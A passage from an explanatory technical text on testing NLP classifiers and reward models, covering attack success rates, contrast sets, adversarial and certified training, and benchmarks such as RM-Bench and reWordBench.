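± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 attacked texts and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the rate for all such texts could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,070 texts. For contrast consistency, the sample size is the number of sets, not the number of edited examples.

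The formula fails when an attack never succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. If an attack would succeed on 3% of all texts, a sample of 100 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. So even that particular attack could plausibly have a true success rate of up to about 3% after zero successes in 100 attempts.

Comparing two models is harder than measuring one. If each has a success rate near 50% on its own sample of 100 texts, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. Testing both on the same texts usually helps, because some texts are easy or hard for both models and a paired analysis can account for this. These margins don't cover errors from a weak search or from edits that the contrast set's authors overlooked.

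### Average-case and worst-case sensitivity

A tester can edit texts without consulting the model, for example by adding common misspellings, and count how many of the model's answers change. This measures *average-case* sensitivity, meaning sensitivity to ordinary variation rather than to edits chosen to fool the model.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, measured average-case sensitivity in French. They edited examples from seven tasks, including rating product reviews and natural language inference. Some edits left out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), while others left out accents ("ecole" for "école") or replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. The heavier edits changed about 5% of words for apostrophes and 10% for accents and typing errors. Two language models screened all the edits for changes to the right answer, and people checked a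 sample.

Yu and colleagues tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 3,360 examples. The heavier edits lowered accuracy by only 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points but changed between 4.5% and 11.5% of the answers. The smallest Qwen3 model, for example, changed 5.89% of its answers. Of all its answers, 3.42% went from right to wrong, 1.64% went from wrong to right, and the remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. The drop in accuracy is only the difference between the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right percentages, so it doesn't show most of the changes.

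The closest equivalent to an attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. Based on the published figures, that share was 2.9% to 8.5% for the heavier edits, depending on the model.

An average like this does not determine how often an attacker with many attempts would succeed. Suppose a random edit makes a correct answer wrong 3% of the time and an attacker can try 50 edits per text. If all texts were equally fragile and the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed on 1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup> = 78% of them. But if a quarter of the texts accounted for all the failures, each edit would work 12% of the time on those texts and never on the others. The attacker would then fool the model on nearly all of that quarter, or about 25% of all texts.

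The French results look more like the second case. Yu and colleagues sorted the originally correct answers by margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two answers. The quarter with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 94% of the answers that the heavier edits made wrong. A real attacker could still do better than 25%, because a search can combine several edits that each lower the model's confidence a little and is not limited to typing errors.

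In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) found larger effects in natural language inference. They generated rewordings that the model under test judged equivalent to the original sentence, then checked whether its answers stayed the same. Performance fell by an average of 12.92% on data like the model's training data and 23.71% on data from elsewhere. The models, language and edits all differ from those in the French experiment, so the comparison does not show how much of the larger fall came from using a model to choose the edits.

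### Searching for changes that a model ignores

An attack can also search for label-changing edits. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) looked for edits that should change a model's answer but don't. They call over-invariance "undersensitivity". They mainly tested a large version of BERT on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. When the paragraph doesn't contain the answer, as is the case for some of the questions, the model should give "no answer".

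One attack on question-answering models replaces names in the question with others of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. For example, when asked for Fort Caroline's new name after a Spanish attack, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. When "Fort Caroline" was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT still answered "San Mateo", with 99% confidence.

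Let a be the model's answer to the original question x, and let P(a | x) be its probability. The search succeeds when it finds an edited question x′ for which

P(a | x′) > P(a | x)

Welbl and colleagues chose this condition to exclude cases where the model keeps its answer but becomes less confident. However, a classifier that always answered "positive" with the same confidence would never meet the condition, so it would pass both this test and an ordinary attack. A tester could catch such a classifier by counting as a failure any case where the true label changes but the answer doesn't, regardless of confidence.

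The attack on names succeeded on 44.0% of questions when it sampled up to 32 candidate names at each step, and on 54.7% when it sampled up to 256. The attack that replaced words by part of speech succeeded more than 60% of the time with a small search and up to 95% with a larger one.

Jia and Liang point out that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so label-changing edits are easier to find than label-preserving ones. But random replacements can also produce nonsense, so label-changing edits need checking too. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful edits of each kind and judged 84% of the name replacements and 51% of the part-of-speech replacements valid. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense or left the correct answer unchanged. Multiplying these shares by the highest success rates lowers the rate from 54.7% to about 46% for name replacements and from 95% to about 48% for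 part-of-speech replacements, so the gap between them almost disappears. The correction is rough because each share comes from only 100 edits and a question with an invalid edit may also have a valid one.

The search finds over-invariance without experts having to write each edit, but its results depend on the model. RoBERTa was vulnerable on 34.5% of the questions. A new search against BERT succeeded on 90.7% of those questions, but the edits found against RoBERTa met the success condition on BERT for only 17.5%. The two models were weak on many of the same questions but usually to different edits, so reusing one model's edits would miss many of the other's failures.

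### Adversarial data collection

In adversarial data collection, people search for examples that fool a model. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave crowd workers a passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a live model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in each of two later rounds. Other people checked the hypotheses that fooled the model. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model with the new data and repeated the process.

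The resulting dataset, ANLI, can expose weaknesses that no synonym list or expert's plan would cover. One passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. A worker wrote that they are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. This contradicts the passage, but the model labelled it entailment. Because the worker wrote a new hypothesis instead of editing an existing one, the mistake does not show whether the model was over-sensitive or over-invariant.

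People are also slow to find adversarial examples. Each verified example took an average of 283 seconds, compared with one to three minutes for most contrast-set edits. Across the three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors (9.5% of all examples).

The ANLI test sets contain only examples that fooled the model in use at the time, so they are poorly suited to comparing that model with others. The BERT model from the first round scored 0% on that round's test set by design, while RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, scored 47.6%. On the third round's test set, which workers had written against RoBERTa models, BERT scored 28.8% and RoBERTa 22.1%, even though RoBERTa scored higher on the ordinary SNLI and MultiNLI tests.

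*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also reports that adversarial collection made examples harder for all the models compared but tended to hurt the model in the loop most. The evidence is limited because only two of those models had been used in the loop, but it supports Gardner and colleagues' advice to write contrast sets without consulting a model.

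### Choosing a test for a purpose

For a spam filter, attacks should weigh more than contrast sets, because spammers can try many versions of a message and reuse whatever gets through. The tester should attack the whole system, including any spell-checker or normalisation, and concentrate on getting spam past it. An edited message should count only if it still delivers its advertisement or scam. New ways of rewriting messages will appear, so the tester should repeat the attacks regularly.

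The published results should include the success rate for each kind of edit at several query limits, the attacker's access to the model, the number of messages and the margin of error. They should also include the share of ordinary mail that the filter blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. A small contrast set would add useful information, for example by pairing a genuine bank notice with a copy that asks the customer to reply with a password.

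A medical triage classifier might label patients' messages "urgent" or "routine". Some patients may exaggerate to be seen sooner, but a greater danger is that the classifier misses a small but important difference, such as that between "I took two tablets" and "I took twenty tablets". Contrast sets should therefore count for more than adversarial attacks here, and clinicians should write and label them. Besides consistency, the developers should report how often the classifier labels urgent messages routine and routine messages urgent, broken down by the kind of change, such as negation, dose or duration.

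Patients also write in a hurry, so a triage classifier needs an average-case test with typing errors. Developers should report how many answers go from right to wrong, because answers that go from wrong to right can offset them in the net change in accuracy. They should also report results with and without spelling correction, which recovered 0.21 to 0.92 points of accuracy under the heavier edits in the French experiment.

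That experiment also suggests that sending messages with small margins to a person could catch many of the errors that typing mistakes cause. This would protect less well against over-invariance. BERT became more confident after the question changed from Fort Caroline to Oppenheimer, so a rule based on low confidence would have let that answer through.

For a research benchmark, a fixed contrast set should count for more than an adversarial attack, because researchers need to compare models on the same examples. Label-changing edits may also separate models that look similar on an ordinary test. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020), the largest version of a reading model scored 13–15% higher than its base version, in relative terms, on ordinary questions and 93% higher on a measure that uses passages with small changes of meaning.

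The benchmark's developers should report accuracy on the originals and the edited versions, consistency, the number and size of the sets, margins of error and human scores on the same examples. They should also give the release date and keep some sets private, so that later users can judge the risk of leakage. Another precaution is to include test examples from workers who wrote nothing for the training set, as ANLI does. A RoBERTa model trained on ANLI scored 49.7% on those examples, compared with 53.7% on the whole test set, which may mean that it had learned some of the other workers' writing habits.

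Researchers can report attack results alongside the contrast-set scores if they run a new search against each model. They should publish the constraints, the search method, the query limit and the share of successful edits that people judged to preserve the label.

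## Why training against attacks can make a classifier ignore real changes

If replacing words with synonyms fools a classifier, its developer can add the edited texts to the training data with their original labels and retrain it. This *adversarial training* teaches the classifier to keep its answer after a small edit. But some small edits change the true label, and the classifier may learn to ignore those too. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a general argument for this trade-off and tests it on images.

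### Why no single radius works

Training of this kind needs a rule for which edits are small. The usual rule sets a distance d(x, x′) between two inputs and a radius r, and the model has to give the same answer to every x′ within r of x. Tramèr and colleagues call the distance *aligned* with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. That is, whenever O(x<sub>1</sub>) = O(x) and O(x<sub>2</sub>) ≠ O(x),

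d(x, x<sub>1</sub>) < d(x, x<sub>2</sub>)

If there is even one exception, the distance is *misaligned*.

Counting changed words gives a distance that is badly misaligned with the verdict. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" differ by one word but have opposite verdicts. "I enjoyed the movie" has the same verdict as "The film was good" but differs from it in all four words. A radius of one, two or three words requires the model to label "The film was bad" positive and doesn't cover the paraphrase, so the model may still get the paraphrase wrong. A radius of four covers the paraphrase but still requires the model to mislabel "The film was bad". A radius below one avoids that mistake but covers no edits, including the paraphrase.

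The general argument has the same two cases. Let d* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, and suppose some input x<sub>1</sub> with the same label as x is farther from x than d*. If r is less than d*, the training does not cover x<sub>1</sub>, so the model may be over-sensitive there. If r is at least d*, the model has to give the nearest label-changing input the same answer as x. If the model is right about x, it is therefore wrong about that input, which makes it over-invariant.

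With a small radius, the model may still classify x<sub>1</sub> correctly, because it may have learned to handle paraphrases in some other way. A large radius makes a mistake certain wherever the training works as intended. The argument therefore limits what a fixed radius can guarantee, but it does not show that every classifier must fail.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance, which would remove the problem, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Suppose a developer had an aligned distance for film reviews. The developer could store one positive and one negative review, and give each new review the label of whichever was closer. Because the distance is aligned, that label would always be right, so the developer would already have a perfect classifier and no need for robust training. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned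 distance by setting it to 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

This proof relies on a very strict definition of an aligned distance, which has to place a positive review closer to every other positive review, of any film, than to a negative version of itself. A developer might be satisfied with a distance that places faithful paraphrases closer to the original than label-changing edits, and the proof does not show how hard that would be to build. Word-substitution attacks use similarity checks for roughly this purpose, and people's judgments of the edited texts show how often those checks fail.

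### A certified classifier that ignored the edits

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to resist fairly large changes. One of these classifiers was mathematically proven to label at least 87% of the test images correctly under any attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

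An automated attack took 100 test images and shifted each one towards a different digit, staying within that limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. People then labelled the altered images. For 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-edited ones, at least 70% of the labels were the same new digit.

The certified classifier agreed with people on 63% of the automated images, or 60% according to the paper's introduction, and on 12% of the hand-made ones. A classifier that ignored the edits would also have scored 63% and 12%, because those are the shares of images whose label had not clearly changed. The certified classifier came close to this, giving 96% of the automated images their original label. The proof is correct, but it uses the original labels as the right answers, and many of the images it covers no longer show the original digit.

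An ordinary classifier with no defence did better than every defended model in the comparison. On the automated images whose label had changed, it gave the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a defended model called Binary-ABS. These percentages are rough because there were only 37 such images. By the usual measure, Binary-ABS looked robust, with 60% accuracy under attacks of the same size. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models to resist larger and larger changes, the models agreed less and less with people.

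Such a model can do well on an ordinary test set because the data systematically leave out some kinds of input. MNIST, for example, contains tidy, centred digits and hardly any that are halfway between a 3 and a 5. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which each input has two numbers. The first, x<sub>1</sub>, is either +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second, x<sub>2</sub>, is either +1 or −1 and is nearly unrelated to the label in general, but almost always matches it in the collected data.

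Suppose an edit can change each number by up to 0.99, which is enough to reverse the sign of x<sub>1</sub>, and with it the true label, but not the sign of x<sub>2</sub>. A classifier that relies only on x<sub>2</sub> will score well on the collected data and never change its answer under attack, so it looks both accurate and robust. Yet an attacker can always find an edit that makes its answer wrong. In film reviews, the title could be like x<sub>2</sub>. Replacing ordinary words with synonyms doesn't change the title, so training against such edits could favour a classifier that relies on titles over one that relies on the opinions expressed.

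Tramèr and colleagues also tried rotating and shifting the training images, which makes misleading patterns less reliable. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended classifier.

### Synonyms and antonyms in natural language inference

Chen and colleagues, who found that BERT overlooked the change from "difference" to "sameness", tested whether text classifiers have the same problem. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI in several ways, then ran two attacks. The synonym attack works much like TextFooler and succeeds if the model changes its answer. The antonym attack replaces one word in either sentence with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. It leaves out neutral pairs because an antonym may well leave their label unchanged.

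One of the training methods was SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which replaces random words with synonyms throughout training and keeps the original labels, without checking whether the replacements fool the model. Another was A2T (Yoo and Qi, 2021), a more traditional form of adversarial training. The last two rows for each model in the table are versions of Chen and colleagues' own method, *balanced adversarial training*.

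| Model and training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced (pairs) | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| BERT, balanced (triplets) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
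| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced (pairs) | 87.2% | 27.3% | 38.7% |
| RoBERTa, balanced (triplets) | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much harder to fool with synonyms, but the antonym attack's success rate rose by about 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. These rises are averages over three training runs and are several times the variation between runs. BERT's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and resistance to synonyms would have seen a clear improvement.

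The size of the effect depends on the data. With BERT, SAFER raised antonym success by 2 points on SNLI, 5 on the Quora question pairs and 9 on MRPC, another set of possible paraphrases. Chen and colleagues also tried adding and removing negations, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". With these changes, they found a trade-off on the Quora questions but no significant one on MultiNLI.

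The A2T results show that training against attacks does not always make a classifier more likely to ignore real changes. On MultiNLI, A2T cut the success rate of synonym attacks by 11 to 15 points and left the success rate of antonym attacks almost unchanged. For BERT on the Quora questions, it even lowered the success rate of antonym attacks, from 44.9% to 36.3%. These figures come from single runs, so small differences are unreliable.

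One possible explanation is that A2T enforces less invariance than SAFER, as its smaller effect on the synonym attack suggests. The two methods also differ in other ways, but results from SAFER alone are consistent with this explanation. When Chen and colleagues trained SAFER models with smaller batches (fewer examples per update), the synonym attack succeeded less often and the antonym attack more often.

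The source of the synonyms may also matter. Chen and colleagues took each word's synonyms from its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, keeping those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Antonyms can pass that threshold in ordinary embeddings, and if some did here, SAFER would have trained the models to ignore the change from a word to its antonym.

The antonym success rates are probably too high for every method, because an antonym doesn't always change the label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a premise that says the weather is great, so "we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise odd, but it still supports the hypothesis that "we should have some outdoor activities". A model that keeps its answer is right, but the attack still counts as a success. Some of the rise under SAFER could therefore come from models that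 had correctly learned to ignore irrelevant words. Human labels for the edited pairs would show how much of the rise this explains.

### Training on both kinds of edit

Balanced adversarial training gives the model a synonym edit and an antonym edit of each training text. It tries to bring the synonym edit closer to the original in the model's internal representation and push the antonym edit away. Let x<sub>syn</sub> and x<sub>ant</sub> be the two edits and let d be the distance between representations, from 0 to 1. The version that uses triplets adds this term to the ordinary training loss, multiplied by a weight:

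max(0, d(x, x<sub>syn</sub>) + m − d(x, x<sub>ant</sub>))

The margin m sets how much farther away the antonym edit should be than the synonym edit, and a margin of 1 worked best. If the synonym edit is at a distance of 0.1 and the antonym edit is at 0.2, the term is 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9. If training then moves the antonym edit to 0.7, the term falls to 0.4.

The version that uses pairs treats the two edits separately:

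α d(x, x<sub>syn</sub>) + β max(0, m − d(x, x<sub>ant</sub>))

The weights α and β set how much each kind of edit matters. This amounts to learning a distance that better matches the labels, at least for synonyms and antonyms.

Training BERT with triplets lowered the antonym attack's success rate on MultiNLI from 57.5% to 34.3% and the synonym attack's from 36.6% to 25.7%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. A single model can therefore become more robust to both attacks. But the synonym attack's success rate was far lower against SAFER, at 10.6%, and the trade-off also appeared within the balanced method. Raising α, the weight on synonyms, made the antonym attack more successful, and raising β made the synonym attack slightly more successful.

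The gain on antonyms is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the training and the attack both use antonyms from WordNet. A model could learn that any antonym changes the answer, which would be wrong for the weather example. Testing the balanced models on expert-written contrast sets would show whether they had learned more than this rule.

### What a certificate guarantees

A *certificate* is a proof that no edit in a specified set changes the model's answer to a given text. It guarantees that no search will find such an edit, which a failed attack does not. The usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test texts that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate.

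Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, proved this for word replacements. Their edits can replace any combination of words, each with one of up to eight similar words, subject to a fluency check. The median IMDb review has about 10<sup>31</sup> edited versions, too many to test one by one, so they instead calculate a range for each number inside the network that is wide enough to cover every allowed replacement.

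Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a score, adds up the scores and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. In a two-word review, "superb" and its allowed replacements score between 0.7 and 0.9, while "slow" and its replacements score between −0.4 and −0.1. The total is always between 0.3 and 0.8, so no combination of replacements can change the answer. A neural network requires the same kind of calculation at every layer. The ranges can include values that no real combination of words produces, so the lack of a certificate doesn't prove that an attack would succeed.

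Jia and colleagues trained models to keep these ranges narrow. Their best IMDb model, a convolutional network, had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 test reviews. Its accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0%, so its true accuracy against this set of edits lies between the two. The same kind of network with ordinary training scored 7.9% under the attack. Adding four randomly edited copies of each training review raised that only to 35.2%, because a few random edits cover so little of the set of possible edits. Training the network to keep the ranges narrow lowered its ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

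They also considered treating all similar words as the same word, which would guarantee robustness. But when they grouped each word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that distinguishes "good" from "bad" has to change its answer somewhere on the chain between them, and a text at that point cannot have a certificate. It therefore can't be invariant to similar words around every text.

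Calculating ranges works poorly for deeper networks. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges for BERT grow until they are useless. Later methods mostly use *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a few edits cannot change the result. SAFER can produce certificates this way, using synonyms as the random changes. *Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER added some robustness but reduced ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%, because its synonym sets link many unrelated words. However, the paper presents a rival method, and Chen and colleagues saw almost no such loss with BERT on MultiNLI.

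*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The method randomly deletes words or pieces of words, removing a larger share from longer texts because they can lose more without becoming unclear. It raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods. On some data, a typical certificate covered up to 30 orders of magnitude more edited texts.

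For some texts, this growth makes the classifier worse, although Huang and colleagues treat it as an improvement. Suppose a model labels "The film was good" positive and has a certificate for any single edit. The certificate covers "The film was bad", so the model must label that review positive too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only "a syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. An earlier paper from the same group, *CERT-ED* (2024), notes that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while detecting fake news usually relies on features spread across the text. A certificate for a few edits therefore makes more sense for a long news article than for a one-line review.

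Smoothing still gives substantial protection against attacks. In the *CERT-ED* experiments, TextFooler cut an undefended model's accuracy on IMDb to 8.0%, while the smoothed model was 54.0% accurate under attack. Without an attack, the smoothed model was less accurate than the undefended one, at 87.9% compared with 94.8%.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, using only its answers. Their method first cuts a text down to its most important words. It then repeatedly keeps a random selection of s of the n remaining words, replaces the others with synonyms and asks the model for a label. If an attacker changes d words, the chance that at least one of them is among the s words kept is

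Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With two labels, the method issues a certificate for d changed words if

p − γΔ > 0.5

where p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the answers. The factor γ is the largest possible chance that the answer changes when the selection includes a changed word.

The safe choice is γ = 1, but *CluCERT* sets γ approximately equal to p, which relies on an independence assumption. If a text has 20 words, of which six are kept each time and one is changed, then Δ = 0.3. With p = 0.75, the safe choice gives 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, which is too low for a certificate, while the approximation gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, which is high enough. The resulting certificate may not hold if the independence assumption is wrong, and it applies to the shortened text, not the original.

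The average certified radius was 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the SST-2 figure is lower because the sentences are short and depend on a few emotional words. If so, the lower figure may be desirable, since changing one of those words should often change the answer.

A certificate covers only the edits in its set, so one for word replacements doesn't cover paraphrases. It also doesn't test whether the model changes its answer when the true label changes. A classifier that always answers "positive" would have a certificate of unlimited size for every positive review. Jia and colleagues call their kind of robustness "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language.

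### Training on label-changing edits

Counterfactual training data should have the opposite effect, because each pair shows the model a small edit that changes the label. This training is meant to teach the model what determines the label, so that it does better on text from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues' sentiment classifiers did improve on such text, but natural language inference models gained no more from rewritten pairs than from ordinary examples.

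*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* gives two reasons for the mixed results. First, a model may learn to rely on the words that workers edit, which do determine the label, and neglect other useful evidence. For example, if most edits add or remove a negation, the model can tell the versions apart without learning that "two dogs" and "three dogs" differ. Second, the edits can strengthen a misleading pattern already in the data. If "not" is already common in contradictions and workers keep adding it to create new ones, the model can become even more likely to treat it as a sign of contradiction.

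Both problems resemble what happened with SAFER, where training on one narrow kind of edit made the model better at handling that kind and sometimes worse at handling others. More varied edits helped with the SNLI rewrites and may also help with sentiment. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) trained sentiment classifiers on generated rewrites that changed more of the text than minimal edits do. These classifiers did better on text from other sources than classifiers trained on minimal edits, but the rewrites still had to stay fairly similar to the originals to be useful.

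*PairCFR* (2024) changes the training method instead of the edits by adding a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of similar examples together and pushes dissimilar ones apart, much as balanced adversarial training does. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* suggests that experts could guide crowd workers towards edits that break known shortcuts. This would bring some of the planning behind contrast sets into the training data, but would take more expert time.

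## Both tests applied to reward models and language-model judges

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which estimates how good people would find the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce responses that get higher rewards. They also use reward models to pick the best of several responses. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade a response or choose the better of two.

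Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, describe a reward model as a text classifier and test it as one, by checking which of two responses gets the higher reward. Let R(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. Most reward models learn from pairs in which people preferred one response, and the usual training formula turns the two rewards into a probability that y<sub>1</sub> is better than y<sub>2</sub>:

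P(y<sub>1</sub> is better) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(R(x, y<sub>1</sub>) − R(x, y<sub>2</sub>))</sup>)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability. The labels are "first" and "second", and the true label is the position of the response that competent readers would prefer. *Reward Auditor* (2025) also lists reward models that are language models choosing between the responses directly, so there is no sharp line between reward models and judges.

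Both tests apply to reward models with a small adjustment, because a slight change in reward can be harmless. A reward model passes an adversarial attack if an edit that should not matter leaves the better response with the higher reward, and it passes a contrast set if an edit that introduces an error lowers the reward. Failures on either test matter more here than in most classifiers, because RLHF trains the language model to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

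### One right answer and two wrong ones

Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat's survival depends on a radioactive atom. A reward model with eight billion parameters scored three short answers:

| Answer | Label in RM-Bench | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The cat illustrates "quantum superposition" | Correct | 4.48 |
| The same text with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" | Wrong | 4.47 |
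| The same wrong text with a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | Wrong | 4.66 |

The error lowered the reward by only 0.01, which corresponds to a 50.2% preference for the correct answer under the formula above. The closing phrase raised the reward by 0.19 without correcting anything, so the longest answer received the highest reward.

The model fails both tests. It is over-sensitive because adding the phrase to the wrong answer reverses the ranking, even though that answer is still worse than the correct one. Replacing the correct answer with the long wrong one introduces an error but raises the reward by 0.18. More generally, if an error lowers the reward by e and extra length or formatting raises it by b, the model scores the longer wrong answer higher whenever b is greater than e.

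The label is open to some doubt, because the cat's state in the thought experiment is entangled with the atom's, and a physicist might not call the second answer wrong. Even so, it would be odd for a closing phrase to count nearly twenty times as much as the main claim.

### Edits that should not change the ranking

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, started from RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They applied 28 kinds of edit that should not change which response is better. Some edits follow a template, such as one that puts ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate ordinary noise such as typing errors, or paraphrase the text with a language model. The rest are specific to particular subjects, such as one that renames the variables in a Python program. Quotation marks might justify a slightly lower reward,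 so Wu and colleagues put them around both responses and checked only the ranking.

The researchers designed the edits without searching for ones that fool a particular model, and they expect a targeted attack to do more damage. Even so, all ten of the leading reward models became much less accurate, and many results were below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven that were classifiers returning a score, the model that was most accurate on the original texts was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

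In every maths item in RewardBench, the right solution puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so format alone is enough to identify the right one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on format would have fallen to zero, so this one was also using the content.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar rewards. For a response y with a human score s and a paraphrase ỹ, the training loss is the average of

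(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where α sets the weight on similarity. The table compares this model with one that had ordinary training.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training, original texts | Ordinary training, edited texts | Paraphrase training, original texts | Paraphrase training, edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
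| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training reduced the fall in accuracy on Chat Hard, the category with subtler differences, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original texts. On Safety, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on both versions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training data with no explicit safety examples. Alternatively, the model may have learned to ignore some real differences, as some classifiers do after training on synonyms. Edits that introduce errors would help distinguish these explanations, but *reWordBench* doesn't include any.

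The new model was still more useful for choosing responses. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses, or to train a language model on such selections. The judge, Llama-3-70B, chose the output obtained with the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of comparisons, but it had also written the paraphrases used for training.

### Subtle errors in different styles

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects errors, including when the wrong response looks more impressive. It has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for maths and 441 for safety. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct response, inserted factual errors to make the wrong one, and had people check both. For code and maths, they sampled several solutions from GPT-4o and kept one right and one wrong. The chat items are therefore close to a contrast set, but two maths solutions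 may differ in much more than the error.

GPT-4o then rewrote each response in plainer styles, so each one exists as a short summary, as detailed plain text and as detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing the three right versions with the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "Easy" if the right response has the more elaborate style, "Normal" if the styles match and "Hard" if the wrong response is more elaborate.

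A model that ignored style would score about the same on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, while one that looked only at style would score 100%, about 50% and 0%. Among the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested, the one with the best average scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. On the Hard comparisons, it was right only 28.4% of the time in maths and 30.7% in code, so it usually preferred the more elaborate wrong answer.

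Scores have since risen sharply. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs of responses that people and language models selected together. Their main eight-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on Hard, and an experimental version with more data scored 93.5%. Both start from the same base model as the 2024 leader, so the training data probably explains most of the gain. However, the developers reported these scores themselves. RM-Bench was also already public when they published the scores, and overlap with the training data, which came from more than 40 public sources, could have raised them.

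Models trained on older data still prefer elaborate responses. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on an earlier Skywork dataset, and it scored 42.4% on Hard. They cite a finding that people chose the longer response in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets of this kind. A rule that always picked the longer response would therefore beat guessing on those datasets without using the content.

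Wang and colleagues estimated how giving each training pair more or less weight would affect the model's errors on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. The table shows the retrained model's results alongside those of the earlier models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
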